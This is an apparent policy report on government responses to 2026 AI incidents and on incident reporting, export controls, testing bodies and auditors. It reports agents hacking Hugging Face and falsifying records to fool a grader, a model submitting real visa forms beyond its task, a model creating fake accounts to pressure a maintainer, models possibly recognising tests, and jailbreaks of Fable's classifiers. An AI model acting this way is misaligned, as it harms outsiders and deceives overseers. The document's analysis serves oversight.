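There is a good case for the arrangement. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own investigation was still going on, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected. When they reported that the set was incomplete, it invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. The final set covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board the agents had used to coordinate the attack. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth.

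Criticism of the voluntary investigations is mostly about what the investigators could not examine. GovAI, an AI policy research group, writes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the recent investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. No independent party has published a check of OpenAI's account of its own response. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

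Wijk and colleagues also disclosed a concern that their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after serious incidents. They wrote that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. The concern mattered even without a threat from OpenAI, because METR can study secret models only when companies give it access.

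### Anthropic's search and the British test

Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old records. Its first review found three cases of unauthorised access in 141,006 test runs and missed a fourth.

Outside inspectors would have trouble finding such cases by sampling. With three incidents in 141,006 runs, an inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing even one. To check a developer's claim that it has had no incidents, an inspector has to be able to search all of its runs.

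In July a British government body, the AI Security Institute, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted.

Because the institute ran the test itself, it did not have to ask a company what had happened, and it could replay the scenario with different details. The model attacked just as often when the institute told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often stated that they were being tested, so they may only have become better at recognising a test.

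This shows how a government can depend less on a developer. But the institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so it was investigating an accident it had helped to cause. Like OpenAI, it had an interest in how the incident was explained. Anthropic published its own assessment, in which it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Only Anthropic could look for the cause in the model's training.

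### The visa forms

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead.

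Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the model sent one application in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. By then the department had held the first application for about five months. It presumably had no way to tell that an AI model had submitted the form, because an incomplete form from a model would look much like one from a careless applicant.

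Hugging Face noticed the agents within days because they did things no ordinary user would do. The visa forms came in through a public page that anyone can use, so they looked like normal activity from outside. Governments will probably depend most on developers for incidents like the visa forms. These are also likely to be less harmful, although a false murder tip could send detectives after an innocent person.

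### The rules in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 and also known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. State officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not reach the threshold, according to GovAI. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury;
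- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion of damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth is closer, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified records to fool the program they believed would grade them, and OpenAI was running the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. The developer is the first to judge whether their conduct showed a higher risk of mass casualties, because it has to decide whether to report.

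In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation afterwards. The European Commission now reportedly plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

Neither set of rules would have produced an early warning, because under both, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. California allows 15 days, so if its law had applied, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have made the deadline 25 July.

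A rule covering serious failures inside a company could alert officials sooner. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of its internal system within five days of finding it on 5 July, officials would have heard by 10 July, the day before the worst of the attack on Hugging Face began. They probably would not have understood what the takeover meant, since OpenAI's own leaders had not. But an agency that received such reports from several developers might notice a pattern that a single company would miss. According to Wijk and colleagues, other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards.

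The drawback is that an agency would receive many reports about minor faults and need people who could sort through them. California is still deciding how to apply its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI policy well beyond its borders.

### The White House demands disclosure

The White House reacted quickly to the visa forms. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for AI, said that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The task force added, "This notification and remediation process is not optional."

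Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not mention any penalty for companies that failed to comply. It referred to a memorandum with the leading developers, the White House Accord, which President Trump has called "morally binding". The statement did not set a deadline in days or define an incident, so a company that wanted to comply would have to guess whether the demand covered a model that sent one stray web form.

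The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It gave Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, the job of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has 120 days from the meeting, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

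The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training. The guidance is voluntary. It may help companies that already want to prepare, but officials cannot use it to force a company to hand over its logs.

At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

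### Protecting firms that report

In November the task force changed its approach and urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The government would be offering these companies legal protection in return for information, much as drug companies received protection from lawsuits before they would supply vaccines.

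A simple comparison shows when such an offer might work. Suppose that a company finds an incident nobody else has noticed. If it cares only about money, it will report when

F < pG

where F is what reporting would cost it, G is what it would lose if regulators found out some other way, and p is the chance that they would. If F and G are both $100 million and p is 0.2, silence has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company will keep quiet. If agencies cut the cost of reporting to $10 million, it will report. They could get the same result by leaving F alone and raising the penalty for concealment above $500 million.

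The chance of discovery was high for the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim was already investigating and had found the name of an OpenAI server. It was much lower for the visa forms, which the State Department had not identified after about five months. So protection matters most for incidents that leave little trace outside the company.

The offer has two weaknesses. Washington has not set a penalty for concealment, so G is uncertain and may be small. A promise from federal regulators also would not bind state attorneys general or stop a victim from suing. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and other state attorneys general also approached the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

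Money is not the only motive. Anthropic reported the visa forms before anyone had offered protection, and in its public reply the task force called the model's conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent". If companies expect that kind of reply, a limit on fines may not be enough to persuade them to report. But a company that gets full protection for any report has less reason to prevent the next incident. The agencies could reduce that problem by protecting only companies that report within a few days, preserve their logs and let outside investigators search them.

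## What governments can order and do themselves in an AI emergency

In June 2026 the White House forced an AI company to take its best model offline within hours, but in October it was still asking AI companies to report their incidents. An official doesn't have to understand a model to cancel a contract, impose a fine or order a company to stop selling the model. Officials need much more knowledge to decide whether the model is safe to bring back or to check a company's account of what went wrong.

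### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Its underlying model is exceptionally good at hacking, so Anthropic gave Fable classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and it was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and fixing software flaws.

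Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way around these safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials told him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

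At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It refused. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before any foreign national used either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

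The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The threat of criminal and civil penalties was enough, so Lutnick did not need access to Anthropic's computers or knowledge of how the model worked. Such a threat could not have closed BP's well in 2010.

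### Was the model more dangerous than its rivals?

Officials can switch a model off without understanding it, but they need to know something about it to judge whether the order is worthwhile. Suppose a shutdown costs the company and its customers $50 million a day, and a serious attack would do $5 billion of harm. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the model adds more than one percentage point to the chance of an attack that day. For an 18-day shutdown, the model would have to add more than 18 points over the whole period. The shutdown prevents almost nothing if attackers can get the same help from another company's model.

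The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

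A British finding was more worrying. The head of the UK AI Security Institute team that tries to break models' safeguards wrote on 9 June that the team had jailbroken Fable within a few hours. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. Anthropic called this a minor risk that rival models shared, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the British work had influenced the order.

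The letter did not explain the government's concern. That evening, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had given it only verbal evidence. This time the company lacked information that the government had, and could not be sure which problem it was supposed to fix.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department body that tests models, according to S&P Global (2026). But officials made their 90-minute demand within about a day of Jassy's call to Bessent, so any evaluation must have been very quick or relied on earlier tests. US government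 testers had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and a source close to Anthropic said officials had not objected to the launch. If the earlier tests had shown that Fable was too dangerous, it is hard to see why the government waited for another company to complain.

Amazon was a credible source in one respect, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, but it also sells its own AI models. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, but the order named only Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios that the other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos.

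| Step | Whose expertise the government used |
|---|---|
| Noticing the jailbreak | Amazon's researchers |
| Judging how serious it was | Amazon and other companies that called; CAISI, according to Kessler |
| Writing the order | Commerce Department officials |
| Carrying out the shutdown | Anthropic |
| Designing a fix | Anthropic, with help from Amazon and the government |
| Testing the fix | CAISI and Anthropic |

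### Turning the models back on

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later without agreement. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that nobody knows how to prevent this, which would mean no company could meet the demand.

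The government settled for much less, a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", although the supposed weakness of the old ones had led to the order. On 26 June officials let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

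The 99 percent figure describes one technique and does not show how many other ways around the safeguards exist. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI gave the government a second opinion on the fix, something the government would not have had in the first weeks at Macondo, but the public has only Anthropic's description of that opinion.

Before BP shut its new cap in July 2010, the company and the government agreed on what each range of pressure readings would mean. Nobody had set such thresholds for jailbreaks. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily someone could discover it. A shared scale would have helped in June. But its scores could be used to shut down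 the companies writing it, and an agency without good testers of its own would have to accept the scores those companies gave.

The order may not have been legal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design export controls for AI systems open to the public. Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Kessler said no other department had to approve such a letter. Several members of Congress objected to governing by private letter. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and open process.

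An export order also works only on a model that a company controls and the government knows about. Such an order could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face a month later, because neither officials nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents were responsible.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The June order followed a longer fight over what the military could do with Claude. Early in 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, Claude was the only frontier AI tool available in classified settings, which made it very valuable to the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted the government to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

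On 24 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to sign a document granting full access. If he refused, the Pentagon might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its limits. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security.

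The Pentagon could not immediately replace Claude on classified networks, and Anthropic could bear to lose a military contract because its private business was growing fast. This gave Anthropic a high k in the bargaining formula. The Pentagon could lower k with the supply-chain label, because the label also stopped defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. When Amodei refused, the Pentagon applied the label, and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

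Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and decided that case in its favour on 27 August. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech and denied it a proper hearing. The government's need for Claude weakened its case. Lin thought a genuine fear of sabotage did not fit with the fact that officials had talked about using the Defense Production Act, had kept negotiating a contract after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and were discussing sensitive work with Mythos.

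The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, refused in April to suspend that designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

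Thayer (2026) raises a reasonable worry for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier it cannot do without keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. A general who has planned an operation around Claude would not want to learn halfway through that the model will refuse a task. But the Pentagon could avoid that by asking for the limits in writing and keeping a second supplier ready, so it did not need to call the company a saboteur.

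A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national security agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several companies quickly, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It also tells them to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If agencies apply the second instruction strictly, they may lose some of the suppliers the first is meant to give them.

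AI companies need the government too. While Anthropic was widening access to Mythos, officials objected to one customer, a telecommunications company they suspected of links to China, and Anthropic quickly cut it off. Private firms have no intelligence service to detect such links. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that open hostility with Washington and the risk that the government might turn the models off again could have hindered the sale.

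### Europe's powers

The June order also cut off America's allies. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. A European health ministry that relies on an American model therefore depends on the US government as well as the developer.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under the AI Act, it can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so it does not have to employ all the testers itself.

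The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers think the Act does not reach such cases, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and an escape from a closed test probably does not count as one. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could order a company to withdraw a product but could do little about an unreleased model like the one that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

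An EU investigation would be much slower than Lutnick's letter, but the company would see the case against it and could challenge it in court. The process is suited to deciding fault, but it would not stop an attack in progress.

### The government's own testers

In 2026 the Commerce Department's testing body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

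The center's $10 million budget would pay 40 people at the top federal salary of about $250,000, with nothing left for computers. METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models in its six-day inquiry at about $400,000, so 25 such inquiries at full price would use up the budget. After the June order, Anthropic promised government testers a large allocation of computing power, early access to its models and help from its staff. The center can hardly turn this down, but it would then rely on the company it is testing for much of what the test requires.

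The center has also had trouble keeping a director. According to The Daily Signal, the department chose Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, in April, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, saying only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent body, has been filling in.

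Others have moved between the companies and the center. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the center when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. A small testing body can hardly avoid such moves, since the companies employ most of the people who know how to do the work. But they bring the risk of cultural capture, as described for the 2008 rescue, and the risk that officials will go easy on a future employer. *Trump Administration Launches Tech Force to Recruit AI Talent for Government Modernization* reports that the administration's US Tech Force advertises its short government jobs partly as a way to become more valuable to private employers.

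The center's independence from the White House is also in doubt. The Commerce Department brought in two White House officials to help manage it, and in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The center has stopped publishing its test results, so nobody outside government can tell whether political pressure has changed its conclusions. In August, Congress began asking why it stopped.

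The center gets access to models before release only if the companies consent. In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". The June order may therefore have made voluntary testing more attractive. But although the government had tested Fable, officials had not decided in advance what result would justify blocking a release.

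The UK AI Security Institute is in a better position. Its budget is around $80 million, if the comparison with the American center is right. Its quick jailbreak of Fable shows that a government body can find serious weaknesses without a company's guidance. But the institute is not a regulator and cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model.

### Gold Eagle

Some of the work in an AI emergency is ordinary computer security, which needs no access to the model. In July the administration opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government, industry and open-source software providers use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The Treasury runs it with help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

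Gold Eagle reduces dependence on any one developer, because fixing a flaw protects against every attacker, whichever model they use. It still needs strong AI models to find the flaws and companies willing to disclose their weaknesses. At the end of July the administration had not explained how companies could take part, how it would keep their information confidential or how it would decide what to fix first, as the law firm K&L Gates notes in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

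The Treasury is an odd place for it. CISA's job is to help protect the country's computer networks, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Bessent became the administration's main contact on Mythos largely because he feared attacks on banks. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross's head of policy and Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House's main AI advisers, were also about to leave. In June Amazon did not take its warning to the government's testing center, which may be a sign that companies weren't sure whom to call.

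### Hiring experts in a hurry

An agency short of experts could try to borrow them in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even the US government's quickest hiring methods routinely take three to six months. If the government had started hiring on the day of the Fable order, the first new expert might have arrived in mid-September, more than ten weeks after the order ended.

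The main scheme for borrowing staff from other organisations, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets the government split a salary with the lender but excludes for-profit companies. Agencies can hire people from companies as temporary experts or consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do. A third route allows a wider range of work, but the government and the company cannot split the salary, so an engineer might have to take a large pay cut.

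Other obstacles apply to all three. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get a clearance, which rules out many of the country's AI researchers. Many others own shares or options in their employers, and conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell, which few would do for a job lasting a few weeks. Their employers may also not want to lend them, because companies most need their own experts in a crisis.

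The institute's main proposal is an AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods. They would get pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The institute thinks this is the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough on its own. A cheaper measure is to write crisis clauses into existing contracts and pay some experts a retainer.

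The June memorandum orders something similar, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, is to set it up, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The reserve's value will depend largely on the clearances and conflict rules. A reserve that is only a list of names would shorten the three to six months only slightly. Officials should also decide beforehand whether an engineer who owns OpenAI shares may investigate Anthropic, or they will be writing waivers during a crisis, as the New York Fed did in 2008.

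### The White House Accord

The White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, leaves much of the checking to the companies. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have those standards.

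The companies hire the auditors, so each will presumably choose its own, pay it and be able to replace it. The administration has not announced any rule against this, and in November it had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if the client never asks for leniency.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the rules for auditors can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change the rules for some factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported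 more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so the study does not show how much each one contributed.

The White House could copy most of this. The companies could pay into a common fund, and CAISSI could assign auditors at random and recheck a sample of their work. Rechecking would be the hardest part on $10 million a year, because measuring a model's behaviour takes more skill than measuring smoke. Random assignment would also be difficult while so few groups can do the work, and a developer would object to an auditor who also works for a rival. At the least, the White House could require a company that dismisses its auditor to explain why in writing, and let the auditor reply.

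The internal safety teams have a different weakness, which is that they may only be able to give advice. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test that led to the Hugging Face attack continue after the June alert, and an advisory team might not have stopped it either. The companies have not said publicly whether the new teams will be able to halt a test themselves, or whether they may go straight to the government if a manager overrules them.
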